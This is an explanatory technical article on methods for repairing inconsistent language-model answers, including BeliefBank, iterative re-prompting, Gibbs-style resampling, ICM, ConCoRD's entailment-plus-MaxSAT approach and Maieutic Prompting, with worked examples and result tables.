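Because the memory consists of readable sentences, a person can inspect and correct it. In a brief test by Kassner and colleagues, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the memory after the first batch, six on average. The system then processed the other nine batches with the solver as before. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves.

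The extra 2 points must come from other beliefs that the solver changed because of the corrections. For instance, confirming that a pine is a plant also provides evidence that it isn't a vertebrate, a fish or a bird. The paper calls the result preliminary and doesn't specify whether the average of six corrections is per entity. Six per entity would mean about 500 corrections, which is a lot of work for a 2-point gain.

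### The work of writing rules

BeliefBank can repair answers only in areas for which someone has written rules. Its 2,612 constraints cover common animals, plants and their properties, so they don't help with questions about medicine or law. Mitchell and colleagues say that having to collect the relations explicitly is the obstacle to scaling the method, so they infer relations instead. Retraining the model doesn't necessarily avoid this work. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* does without the solver but trains the model on BeliefBank's hand-gathered rules.

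Recognising when a rule applies is a separate difficulty. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) point out in *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory*, an early draft of the BeliefBank paper, that the facts and rules in the experiment use the same wording, so the match is obvious. Ordinary questions vary in their wording. Macaw confirmed that oxygen is colourless, but answered blue when asked for its colour and green when asked for the colour of the gas plants produce. To catch these contradictions, a system has to turn the answers into statements and identify "the gas plants produce" as oxygen before it can apply any rule about colours.

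The draft proposes replacing many specific rules with a few general patterns, such as "if X is a Y, and Y has Z, then X has Z". This pattern would cover the sparrow, the bird and the feet. "Birds have feet" would become one of the model's beliefs, and the solver could revise it like any other. The published paper also suggests asking the model for the rules directly, with questions such as "Do dogs have tails?" That would remove the manual work but add the model's errors to the rules.

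Asking the model about the rules would also help clarify what BeliefBank's consistency score measures. A model that accepts a swallow as both a bird and a fish breaks a rule that people wrote, but it contradicts itself only if it also accepts that nothing can be both. The experiment didn't test whether Macaw accepts this. The 72.5% for Macaw's raw answers therefore measures agreement with an outside list of rules, and a model could score badly partly because it lacks the knowledge in that list.

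Written rules remain practical where the domain is small and its builders know how it works. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to language-model agents in a simulated setting with districts and resources. The system translates an agent's stated beliefs into a logic program, and a solver called Clingo checks them against constraints fixed in advance. If the check fails, the agent receives an explanation of the inconsistency and has up to three attempts to rewrite its beliefs itself.

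Unlike BeliefBank's facts about animals, an agent's beliefs can also go out of date. Two stored answers may conflict because the world changed between them, even though each was correct when the agent recorded it. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which keeps an explicit belief state for agents on long tasks, therefore checks that each update is consistent with the other beliefs and supported by the agent's observations.

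## Asking again with other answers in view

BeliefBank's solver changes an answer without asking the model again. The system's second mechanism, which Kassner and colleagues call feedback, asks the model again with its earlier answers in the prompt. For example, the model, Macaw, answers yes when asked only whether a swallow has gills, but no when the prompt also contains its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

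The reminder contains nothing that Macaw hadn't already produced, so it isn't obvious why it should help. Kassner and colleagues speculate that it may direct the model towards the relevant fact or resolve an ambiguity. For example, "a swallow has wings" makes clear that the question is about the bird.

### Three stored beliefs in the prompt

The system adds three beliefs to each question, the number that worked best in practice. One version picks them at random from the stored beliefs about the same entity. The other uses the written rules to find beliefs that a new answer could contradict. For "Is a poodle an animal?", a "no" would clash strongly with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are good candidates. This version compares the clashes that a "yes" and a "no" would each cause, and adds the beliefs with the three strongest.

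After the last batch of questions, the scores were:

| Set-up | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random beliefs about the same entity | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver alone | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Most relevant beliefs and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Random reminders raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not raise consistency. This is possible because correcting an answer can break a rule. Suppose Macaw wrongly accepts that a poodle is a bird and that it has wings. If a reminder leads it to deny only the wings, it corrects an error but now violates the rule that birds have wings. Only reminders of the most relevant beliefs improved consistency, probably because those are the beliefs that rules connect to the new answer.

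As a control, Kassner and colleagues put beliefs about other entities in the prompt. F1 ended at about 72 and consistency at about 74, which they describe as not significantly different from the raw answers. That F1 is still nearly 3 points above the raw score, so part of the 8.5-point gain might come from having any such sentences in the prompt.

Feedback added only 0.8 points of F1 to the solver's final result. It helped more early on, when the solver had little evidence. After 30% of the questions, the solver scored 80.5 with feedback and 76.8 without it.

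### How an early error spreads

Without earlier answers in the prompt, Macaw answered yes to "a poodle is a dog". But when the prompt included its earlier answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it answered no. The two answers were then consistent but both wrong. If the question about dogs had come first, its correct answer could have served as context for the question about mammals.

Kassner and colleagues also tried a version in which the order of the questions matters less. They collected Macaw's raw answers to the whole test, then asked every question again with the most relevant of the other answers in the prompt. F1 reached only 74.5, compared with 79.5 when the questions arrived in batches. Each question could draw on the answers to all the others, but nearly half of Macaw's raw "yes" answers were wrong. In the batch version, later questions drew on answers that feedback had already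 improved.

### Repeating the question for several rounds

That experiment asked every question again only once. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, repeat the process. Their aim is to find the answers *y* to a group of questions *x* that the model considers most probable together:

$$\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_n \mid x_n, (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\big)$$

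The full objective averages this sum over random selections and orders of the questions, because the correct answers shouldn't depend on the order. Trying every combination is infeasible, so the method approximates the maximum in rounds. It starts with the model's separate answers. In round *t*, it asks each question *x* again and shows the model *N* other questions with their answers from the previous round:

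$$y_x^{(t)} \sim p\big(\,\cdot \mid x, (x_1,y_1^{(t-1)}),\dots,(x_N,y_N^{(t-1)})\big)$$

This needs only the model's text output, so it also works with models whose weights and probabilities are private. (A variant in the same paper trains the model and so changes its weights.)

On 13 language tasks, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 60.1% to 79.3%. Showing the model examples with correct answers gave 82.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 52.2% to 91.4% on GSM8K, which contains school math problems, but fell from 37.3% to 36.4% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. GPT-4o gained 1 to 3 points on three tests that involve images.

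Most of these gains can't come from removing contradictions, because the answer to one school mathematics problem doesn't imply anything about the answer to another. The examples can, however, show the model what the task is and what an answer should look like. Gadetsky and colleagues say that their method helps only if the model would also improve when given correctly answered examples.

Examples can help even when their labels are random. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked models to judge whether proposed answers were correct. Four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Correct labels still helped more on GSM8K, where accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Using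 the model's own answers as labels took at least two rounds to improve GSM8K accuracy much, so the BeliefBank experiment, which used a single round, may have understated the benefit.

### Redrawing one answer at a time

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, update a single answer at each step. Their method adapts Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample several related variables by repeatedly redrawing one of them given the current values of the rest. For answer *i*, the rule is

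$$q(X_i \mid X_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\,p(X_i \mid X_{-i} \text{ in order } \sigma,\; c_i)\,\big]$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the question, *X*₋ᵢ is all the other questions with their current answers, and σ is a random order. The method shuffles the other questions and answers, puts them in the prompt, draws a new answer to question *i* and moves on to another question. An early wrong answer, such as the one about the poodle, can therefore change when the method returns to that question.

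Ordinary Gibbs sampling assumes that all the conditional probabilities come from one joint distribution, but a language model's may not. Suppose the model gives odds of 9 to 1 that a sparrow has feet when the prompt says it is a bird, and 1 to 1 when the prompt says it is not. In any joint distribution, the odds that it is a bird must then also be nine times higher when the prompt says it has feet than when it says it has none. The model's answers may not meet that condition. Gibbs sampling still converges to a single stable distribution as long as no answer has zero probability, and Choi and colleagues describe the result as a compromise among the conditionals.

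The test used 256 questions each from TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question came with four proposed answers, and the model had to label each one true or false. For each label, the system ran ten passes to reduce the influence of the starting values, then took a majority vote over 25 more, so the model was asked about each proposed answer 35 times. The comparison methods that label in sequence also voted over 25 passes, but each label depended only on the labels before it. All methods except the one that labels each answer separately worked on 64 labels together. The table gives accuracy in percent.

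| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama 8B | GSM8K, Llama 8B | TruthfulQA, OLMo 32B with chat training | GSM8K, OLMo 32B with chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 58.8 | 53.3 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| In sequence, fixed order | 71.4 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 88.7 |
| In sequence, shuffled | 72.0 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 92.2 |
| Gibbs | 74.4 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 92.2 |

Resampling helped most on GSM8K with Llama, which had no chat training. For the strongest model on the same task, labelling in sequence with shuffling did just as well as resampling. Choi and colleagues suggest that this model was already so strong that self-consistency could improve its results only a little.

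These tasks contain logically related answers, since two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if they give different numbers. But when the Llama model without chat training was given only the four answers to one GSM8K problem, Gibbs sampling reached 71.0%, barely above the 69.3% for shuffled sequential labelling. Most of its advantage appeared only when the prompt also included answers to fifteen other problems, which have no logical bearing on the first. So the gain on GSM8K seems to come more from learning the task from examples than from resolving contradictions. Choi and colleagues report accuracy on these tasks but not how often the final labels contradict each other.

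The majority vote can introduce a contradiction. Suppose exactly one of three statements is true, and each statement is the one labeled true in a third of the samples. Every sample is consistent, but two thirds of the samples label any given statement false, so the vote labels all three false.

### Adding explicit constraints to the search

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combine conditioning with explicit constraints. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another. They then use the labels to train a model, but the search itself leaves the weights alone. It tries to maximize

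$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I$$

where *I* counts the contradictions between pairs of labels and α sets the balance between the two parts. The constraints are simple. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the stated rule is that two different answers to one question can't both be true. For Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".

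Subtracting *I* wasn't enough to remove the contradictions, perhaps partly because, with α at its starting value of 50, a gain of just 0.02 in the summed log-probability offsets one contradiction. Wen and colleagues therefore added a repair step, which picks a contradictory pair, lists the label combinations that the constraint allows, and chooses the one with the highest *U*. Each time the search labels an example, it repairs any contradictions this causes before accepting or rejecting the change. It always accepts a change that raises *U* and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

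The constraints also prevent a trivial solution in which every label is the same, because the model can easily predict another "true" when all the other labels are "true". Choi and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities of each label given the others doesn't give the probability of the whole set. For example, suppose two statements are both false with probability 99% and both true with probability 1%. Each label is certain once the other is known, so both sets of labels get the same predictability score.

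When Wen and colleagues removed the constraints, the search on Alpaca almost always collapsed to a single label, while the results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse. They concluded that mutual prediction accounts for most of the method's performance and that the constraints mainly prevent collapse.

The TruthfulQA result is hard to interpret because the constraint leaked the correct labels. Choi and colleagues found that the code groups the proposed answers to a question by whether they are actually true, and Shrivastava and colleagues describe the same problem. In one question about nuclear reactors, three of the four proposed answers are true, so "only one can be true" would be the wrong rule. Of the 16 possible combinations of labels, the code allows only the correct one and its exact opposite, so a confident label for any one answer determines the other three. Removing the constraint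 therefore removes the leaked labels as well as the logic. The Alpaca constraint doesn't leak labels, because the contradiction follows from the wording of the comparisons.

Explicit constraints may matter more than Wen and colleagues concluded. Shrivastava and colleagues made a model's separate answers consistent and trained the model on them, without searching for mutual predictability. On GSM8K, when solutions to one problem gave different numbers, they accepted at most one as true, the most confident. The trained models performed nearly as well as models trained on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. These results test the labels only indirectly, through training. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its labels reached about 75% accuracy but fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, although Wen and colleagues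 confirmed that the settings were the same.

### Conditioning compared with a solver

Conditioning can work without a list of relations. In Choi and colleagues' example about stars, the model may use its own knowledge that Polaris and the North Star are the same, whereas a solver would have to be given that equivalence. BeliefBank's method of choosing the most relevant beliefs is an exception, because it relies on the written rules. Conditioning also produces a new answer in the model's own words, so it can handle open questions as well as yes/no ones.

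Conditioning, however, does not guarantee consistency. A model can read that a swallow is not a fish and still answer that it has gills, whereas a solver with a hard rule must change one of the answers. Conditioning also relies on the model for both the answers and the connections between them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of methods including ICM, finds that they succeed when the model's prior, meaning its probabilities before the search, closely approximates the process that generated the data. A model with a mistaken prior could settle on answers that are consistent but wrong, as Macaw did with the poodle. A correct written rule from outside the model can help in such a case.

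The order of the prompt also affects the results. Choi and colleagues used a chat-trained Llama-3.1-8B to label the four proposed answers to each GSM8K problem in sequence. Accuracy was 74.1% when they kept the same order in all 25 passes and 83.5% when they shuffled it before each pass. In MaxSAT, by contrast, reordering the clauses doesn't change the minimum total weight of violated clauses, although it can affect which of several tied solutions a solver returns.

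Repeated conditioning is also slow. On the GSM8K test with Llama, Choi and colleagues needed less than 5 seconds to get separate answers, but 36 minutes for Gibbs sampling with 64 labels. Sampling took three hours when the prompts weren't arranged to let the model reuse earlier computation. ConCoRD's solver takes only milliseconds per question, but that excludes the time needed to run the neural networks that produce the answers and relations.

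## Inferring the relations with an entailment model

ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection) replaces BeliefBank's written rules with relations that an entailment model estimates, so it can repair answers on subjects that have no written rules.

### From answers to labelled pairs

The base model first produces one or more candidate answers to each question, each with a probability. Open questions need several candidates. The system can correct a wrong "yes" by switching to "no", but it can replace a wrong city only if the model has also proposed another one.

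A second network then rewrites each question and candidate answer as a statement. Mitchell and colleagues trained it on about 67,000 examples. These included half of the BeliefBank facts with their correct answers, and one of ConCoRD's tests uses the same facts. The overlap probably matters little, because the network only rephrases. In that test it also always receives the answer "yes", so it produces "a sparrow has feet" even if the base model answered no. The system records the "no" by reversing the statement's variable.

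The entailment model takes two statements in a given order and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction, equivalence or no relation. ConCoRD keeps the most probable label and its probability. *Improving Logical Consistency in Pre-Trained Language Models using Natural Language Inference*, a Stanford class project by Agarwal, Tew and Tzen that Mitchell mentored, gives an example in which Macaw accepted both that an American bison is a mammal and that it is a bird. An entailment model found a strong contradiction between the two without being given a rule about mammals and birds.

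Labelling the pairs is slow because an average BeliefBank entity has roughly 149 statements, which make about 22,000 ordered pairs. With the largest entailment models, preparing the answers and relations for the seven calibration entities took up to two hours on a graphics card.

### Scoring a set of answers

ConCoRD combines the outputs of the two models in a factor graph. Let *p* be the base model's probability for a candidate and *q* the entailment model's probability for a relation. Accepting a candidate multiplies the score by its odds, and breaking a relation multiplies it by 1 − *q*:

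$$\text{score} = \prod_{\text{accepted candidates}} \frac{p}{1-p} \;\times \prod_{\text{broken relations}} (1-q)$$

Rejected candidates and satisfied relations contribute a factor of 1. A hard constraint gives a score of zero to any choice that doesn't accept exactly one candidate per question.

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model whose top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and another city 0.1 for Georgia. Suppose also that the entailment model gives a probability of 0.9 that the two Tbilisi answers contradict each other. Keeping Tbilisi for both scores 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35. Changing the Afghanistan answer to Kabul scores 0.67 × 9 = 6, and changing the Georgia answer instead scores 1.5 × 0.11 = 0.17, so the system chooses Kabul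 for Afghanistan.

The odds exaggerate the base model's preference here. The model gives Tbilisi 1.5 times the probability of Kabul for Afghanistan, but the ratio of their factors, 1.5 and 0.67, is 2.25, or 1.5 squared. With only two candidates, the odds of each already include the other's probability, so comparing the odds counts the preference twice.

For a yes/no question, the system uses a single statement that can be true or false, so the requirement of exactly one candidate doesn't apply. Keeping the model's answer multiplies the score by its odds, and reversing it multiplies the score by 1. Suppose the model says that a sparrow is a bird with probability 0.95 and that it has no feet with probability 0.60, and the entailment model gives a probability of 0.90 that being a bird implies having feet. Keeping the first answer then adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the logarithm of the score, keeping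 the second adds ln 1.5 = 0.41, and breaking the relation adds ln 0.1 = −2.30.

| Assignment | Sum of logarithms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, no feet | 2.94 + 0.41 − 2.30 | 1.05 |
| Bird, feet | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Not a bird, no feet | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Not a bird, feet | 0 | 0 |

The RC2 solver, which receives the logarithms as clause weights, accepts the feet.

### The entailment correction

As in the earlier example with feet and wings, the solver can satisfy the entailments that start from "a sparrow is a bird" by marking that statement false. It may do so even if the base model accepts most of their conclusions.

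Mitchell and colleagues add a correction that rewards an entailment more when both statements are true. For a belief *b* that entails *s*, the factor becomes

$$\phi(b,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if both are true}\\ 1-q & \text{if } b \text{ is true and } s \text{ is false}\\ \sqrt{1-q} & \text{if } b \text{ is false}\end{cases}$$

This version follows the paper's explanation. The printed formula gives the lowest value when both statements are false, which contradicts that explanation and looks like a misprint.

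Suppose the model accepts that a sparrow is a bird (0.80), is an animal, has wings and has a beak, but denies that it has feet (0.90). Being a bird entails the other four properties, each with probability 0.90. The totals below omit the model's answers about being an animal, having wings and having a beak, which are the same in all three cases.

| Choice | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
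| Leave all the answers | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Accept feet | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Deny bird | 2.20 | −2.41 |

Without the correction, one wrong answer about feet outweighs three correct ones, and the solver concludes that the sparrow is not a bird. With the correction, the solver incurs half a penalty for each of the four entailments if it denies that the sparrow is a bird, so it accepts that the sparrow has feet.

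The correction can also create errors. Suppose the model correctly denies that a poodle is a bird and that it has feathers, each with probability 0.60. These answers don't contradict each other, but if "a poodle is a bird" entails "a poodle has feathers" with probability 0.90, they score 0.41 + 0.41 − 1.15 = −0.33. Accepting both statements scores 0, so the solver would change two correct answers. These sums leave out a tuned setting that controls the weight of answers relative to relations and can reduce this risk.

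In tests, the correction improved five of six combinations of base model and entailment model. The largest gain was for the version of Macaw with 3 billion parameters, whose F1 rose from 0.886 to 0.931. In the sixth combination, which answered questions about images, accuracy fell from 0.810 to 0.804.

### Facts about animals and plants

The first experiment used the BeliefBank facts, with questions such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?" The entailment model received all the statements about one entity, and Mitchell and colleagues tuned the system on the calibration set.

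| Base model | F1, raw | F1, ConCoRD | Consistency, raw | Consistency, ConCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.871 | 0.947 |

With ConCoRD, Macaw-Large scored higher than a model about four times its size did without it. The consistency measure still uses the rules written for BeliefBank, so it provides a check on the relations the entailment model inferred. For both models, enforcing those rules directly gave a lower F1 than enforcing the inferred relations.

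These results aren't comparable with those in the BeliefBank paper, which reports a raw F1 of 0.693 for the same Macaw-Large, compared with 0.831 here. The raw consistency scores also differ by 11 points. Mitchell and colleagues don't explain the difference. The wording of the questions may contribute, since a model can answer differently when a question changes slightly. So neither ConCoRD's higher final F1 (0.914, compared with 0.858 for BeliefBank) nor BeliefBank's larger gain shows which method repairs answers better.

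The choice of questions also affects the baseline. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 statements per entity from the same data, aiming for a balance of true and false ones, and Macaw-Large's raw F1 on this sample was 0.787. A model that accepts nearly every true statement and many false ones gets a higher F1 when the sample contains a smaller share of false statements, even if it behaves the same.

### Questions about images

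The second experiment used ConVQA, a collection of related questions about images, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" The base models were LXMERT and ViLT, which take an image and a question as input. ConCoRD used each model's two most probable answers to each question and inferred relations between answers to different questions about the same image. The test set had 6,751 questions about 725 images.

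Accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.706 for LXMERT and from 0.784 to 0.804 for ViLT. The share of question groups with every answer correct also rose, from 0.360 to 0.409 for LXMERT and from 0.489 to 0.548 for ViLT. This share, which the paper calls "perfect consistency", is a stricter measure of accuracy, because a group with a wrong answer fails even if its answers are compatible. The experiment therefore does not separately measure how often the answers contradict each other.

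In one of the paper's examples of harmful changes, the correct answer wasn't among the two candidates. In another, the system converted an answer into a statement badly, and the entailment model missed the relation that could have corrected the answer. A confident wrong answer also overturned a correct one. One apparent error was only a difference in wording, with "sky" marked wrong because the reference answer was "in sky".

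### Adding a fact at test time

ConCoRD can also use a statement from outside the base model. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in reference documents. For each question, they took four candidate answers from a T5 model and, from the correct document, one sentence containing information about the answer. The entailment model compared that sentence with each candidate, and the solver had to treat the sentence as true.

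In one example, the model's top answer for Australia's first capital was Canberra, and its second was Melbourne. The added sentence said that Melbourne was the initial capital after the federation of 1901, and ConCoRD switched the answer to Melbourne. Removing the sentence would restore the original answer.

The average gains were small. F1, here the word overlap between the chosen answer and the reference answer, rose from 0.332 to 0.351 for the T5 model with 3 billion parameters, from 0.314 to 0.328 for the large version, and from 0.207 to 0.225 for the small one. The test treated each of its 2,713 questions separately, so it measured how well the system uses new information, not whether its answers to different questions agree.

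The test also supplied a sentence known to be relevant, which a deployed system would have to find first. The experiment didn't compare ConCoRD with putting that sentence in the prompt of a model that can use it. Such a model could also produce an answer that wasn't among the four candidates.

### Entailment and contradiction separately

Mitchell and colleagues repeated all the experiments with only one type of relation, retuning the system each time. The table gives F1 for Macaw and T5 and accuracy for LXMERT and ViLT.

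| Base model | Raw | Both types | Contradiction only | Entailment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.827 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| LXMERT | 0.656 | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.700 |
| ViLT | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| T5-Small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| T5-Large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| T5-3B | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

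For Macaw-Large, contradictions produced most of the gain, and entailments alone left F1 slightly below that of the raw answers. For Macaw-3B it was the other way round. The paper doesn't explain this reversal. Because the Macaw statements are all positive, a contradiction can only change a "yes" to a "no", while an entailment can also change a "no" to a "yes". The reversal may therefore reflect different errors by the two models, but some of it could also come from tuning on only seven entities.

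On Natural Questions, the type of relation made almost no difference. Each question must have exactly one answer, so a sentence that supports one candidate and a sentence that excludes the others lead to the same choice.

### Simpler ways to use the labels

Once the entailment model has labelled the pairs, a program can also repair the answers without a solver. Agarwal and colleagues scored each statement by combining the base model's confidence with the support from other statements in the batch. Their program reversed the lowest-scoring answer and recalculated all the scores, repeating this until no score was below a threshold or it had made the maximum number of changes.

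The best version of this method raised F1 from 0.787 to 0.833, and a MaxSAT solver using the same entailment model reached 0.829. Accuracy was about 87% for both. The solver's answers were more consistent, scoring 0.896 compared with 0.858, but it changed more than twice as many answers and made 304 bad flips, compared with 39 for the simpler method. Agarwal and colleagues call the solver experiments preliminary.

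In *LIQMA*, another class project that Mitchell mentored, Liu, Yang and Ng compared a solver with twelve other methods on batches of ten statements. The solver left fewer contradictions than all but one of them. The exception was to ask the base model again in positive and negative form, as in "Is a buffalo a bird?" and "Is a buffalo not a bird?", and keep the more confident answer. But some simpler methods were more accurate than the solver. The solver's result is hard to interpret, because the project describes giving a contradiction with probability 0.9 a weight of only 0.1, when a likely contradiction should carry a larger penalty for being left in place.

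### What a comparison of pairs leaves out

Some contradictions involve only two statements. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

The sparrow example involves three statements, but ConCoRD gives the entailment model only two at a time. To find the error, the entailment model has to predict that being a bird alone implies having feet, which it can do only if it has already learned the general rule that birds have feet.

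The base model's own answer about birds then doesn't affect that constraint. If it had said that birds don't have feet, its three answers would be consistent, but the constraint from "a sparrow is a bird" to "a sparrow has feet" would still penalize them. ConCoRD's gains can therefore come partly from the entailment model's knowledge of the world, as well as from making the base model's answers consistent.

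This is a serious limitation when the rules are local or new. If a company requires a manager's approval for orders above 500 euros, an entailment model trained on public text can't infer from "order 17 is for 600 euros" that order 17 needs approval. Adding the company's rule as a context sentence doesn't solve the problem, because ConCoRD would still compare the rule with one answer at a time.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a conflict can involve any number of claims. For example, a ring of on/off switches could have one claim for each neighbouring pair, stating whether their positions are the same or opposite. If an odd number of claims state "opposite", they can't all be true. Removing any one claim makes the rest consistent, so checking smaller groups would not reveal the contradiction.

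Their system, QXR, therefore prompts a language model to judge whether a whole group of claims is coherent. If it isn't, QXR splits the group repeatedly to find a small unsatisfiable core, then deletes at least one claim from each core it finds. If the model's judgments are always correct, finding a core of *k* claims among *n* takes on the order of *k* log *n* queries. The method needs no list of relations, but it treats all claims as equally reliable, whereas ConCoRD uses the base model's confidence to decide what to change.

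He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets. For comparison, they also asked the same model directly for the largest coherent subset in one step. On VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4% of the valid claims when asked directly and 96.8% with QXR. On FEVER, the same model did better when asked directly, with an F1 of 0.989 compared with 0.964 for QXR.

These results don't show that judging whole groups works better than ConCoRD's approach. All the planted conflicts in VitaminC involve two claims, so a pairwise method could represent them. He and colleagues say exhaustive pairwise or entailment-based methods aren't computationally comparable at scale, and their main experiments don't include one. But thirty claims make only 435 pairs, so a comparison at that size seems feasible.

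### Keeping the uncertainty

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) checks the claims in a long answer against retrieved documents. It also compares pairs and uses the same four labels as ConCoRD, but it computes a probability for each claim instead of choosing one best set. Each claim starts at 0.5 and each document at 0.99, so a document's probability can fall if it conflicts with others, whereas ConCoRD requires its added sentence to be true.

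In FactReasoner, a relation with probability *q* contributes *q* when it holds and 1 − *q* when it fails, so a relation with probability 0.5 has no effect. In ConCoRD, breaking such a relation would still halve the score, unless the confidence threshold had already removed it. In one FactReasoner example, one document supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. Adding a third document that contradicts the second raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

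The main test used 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. With Llama-3.1-70B, FactReasoner reached an F1 of 0.83, while the best of three prompt-based methods reached 0.73. Comparing each claim only with the documents retrieved for it gave 0.71, so most of the advantage came from comparing every claim with every document. Adding the relations between documents didn't improve the result, because most of these relations were equivalences. FactReasoner only assesses answers, but *FactCorrector* (2026) uses similar inference to correct them and reports that this step takes less than 0.05 seconds per case.

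*Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026) uses MaxSAT to choose between possible completions of an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated part. Because the labels for the links between statements are uncertain, the system runs MaxSAT on many possible sets of labels and combines the results. Averaging over the labels doesn't always help. In one failure that the paper analyses, using only the most probable links would have selected the correct completion. The analysis doesn't establish whether the error came from the parser, the translation into formulas, the entailment model or the scoring rule.

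## Testing an answer through generated explanations

ConCoRD needs a set of related questions, whereas *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Qin and colleagues, 2022) starts with a single true/false statement and has the base model generate related statements. The method is named after Socrates' way of drawing out a person's beliefs and eliminating those that lead to contradictions. The model writes reasons for both possible answers, and the system checks whether the model treats those reasons consistently. A MaxSAT solver then chooses the answer that best fits the reasons.

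### Faults in a model's explanations

Models often answer better when prompted to write an explanation first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. But the explanation may be wrong, or the answer may not follow from it. Jung and colleagues inspected GPT-3's responses to 100 commonsense questions and found that in 41% of cases the explanation didn't support the answer. For example, GPT-3 wrote that smoke is a result of fire, then concluded that the statement "smoke is not the source of fire" is false.

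In 33% of cases, the model gave the same label to a statement and its opposite. For example, it labeled as true both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero. In 35% of cases, it labeled its own explanation false. For example, it generated the explanation that butterflies have four wings, but when asked whether they do, it answered "false" because they have two on each side. Some cases had more than one fault.

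Sampling many explanations and voting on their answers, as in self-consistency decoding, reduces the influence of any one bad explanation, but it doesn't check whether the model accepts the explanations or whether they support the answers.

### Growing the tree

Maieutic prompting gives the model an answer and asks for the reason. For the statement "War cannot have a tie", one prompt ends with "True, because" and another with "False, because". In an example from *Maeutic Prompting*, a talk on the method (Welleck, 2022), the model completes the first with "Wars always have a victor and a loser" and the second with "There have been many wars where no victor was declared". Jung and colleagues call these explanations abductive because each starts from an answer and works backwards to what might explain it. They argue that prompting this way brings out reasons the model wouldn't otherwise have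 produced, and makes the reasons more specific.

The system then asks the model whether each explanation *E* is true, and separately whether its negation ¬*E* is true. It can form the negation by adding "It is wrong to say that" to the front. If the two labels are opposite, the explanation is logically integral:

$$\text{integral}(E)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \underset{A\in\{T,F\}}{\arg\max}\;p(A\mid E)\;\neq\;\underset{A\in\{T,F\}}{\arg\max}\;p(A\mid \neg E)$$

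| Label for *E* | Label for ¬*E* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Integral, and the model accepts *E* |
| False | True | Integral, and the model rejects *E* |
| True | True | Not integral |
| False | False | Not integral |

LLaMA-2 70B accepted both the albatross statement and its negation, so the statement would fail this test. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the model is right, because a model that labelled every statement by coin flip would pass half the time.

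If an explanation is integral, the system stops there. Otherwise, it treats the explanation as a new statement and prompts the model for reasons why it is true and why it is false. The system prunes any branch that still ends in a non-integral statement at the maximum depth. The pseudocode in *Maieutic Prompting* appears to reverse the stopping rule and expand the integral statements, but the paper's main text and Welleck's talk both give the rule as described here.

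Jung and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that travelling west far enough from the west coast takes you to the east coast. The "true" explanation, that the Earth is round and you eventually return to where you started, is integral, so that branch stops. The "false" explanation, "You cannot reach the east coast by going west", is not integral, so the model generates two explanations of it. One is integral and stays in the tree, and the system prunes the other.

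The main experiments use three explanations for each answer at the first level and one for each answer at the second. That gives at most 6 + 12 = 18 explanations. Checking all of them takes up to 36 further queries, so the method requires much more computation than asking the question once.

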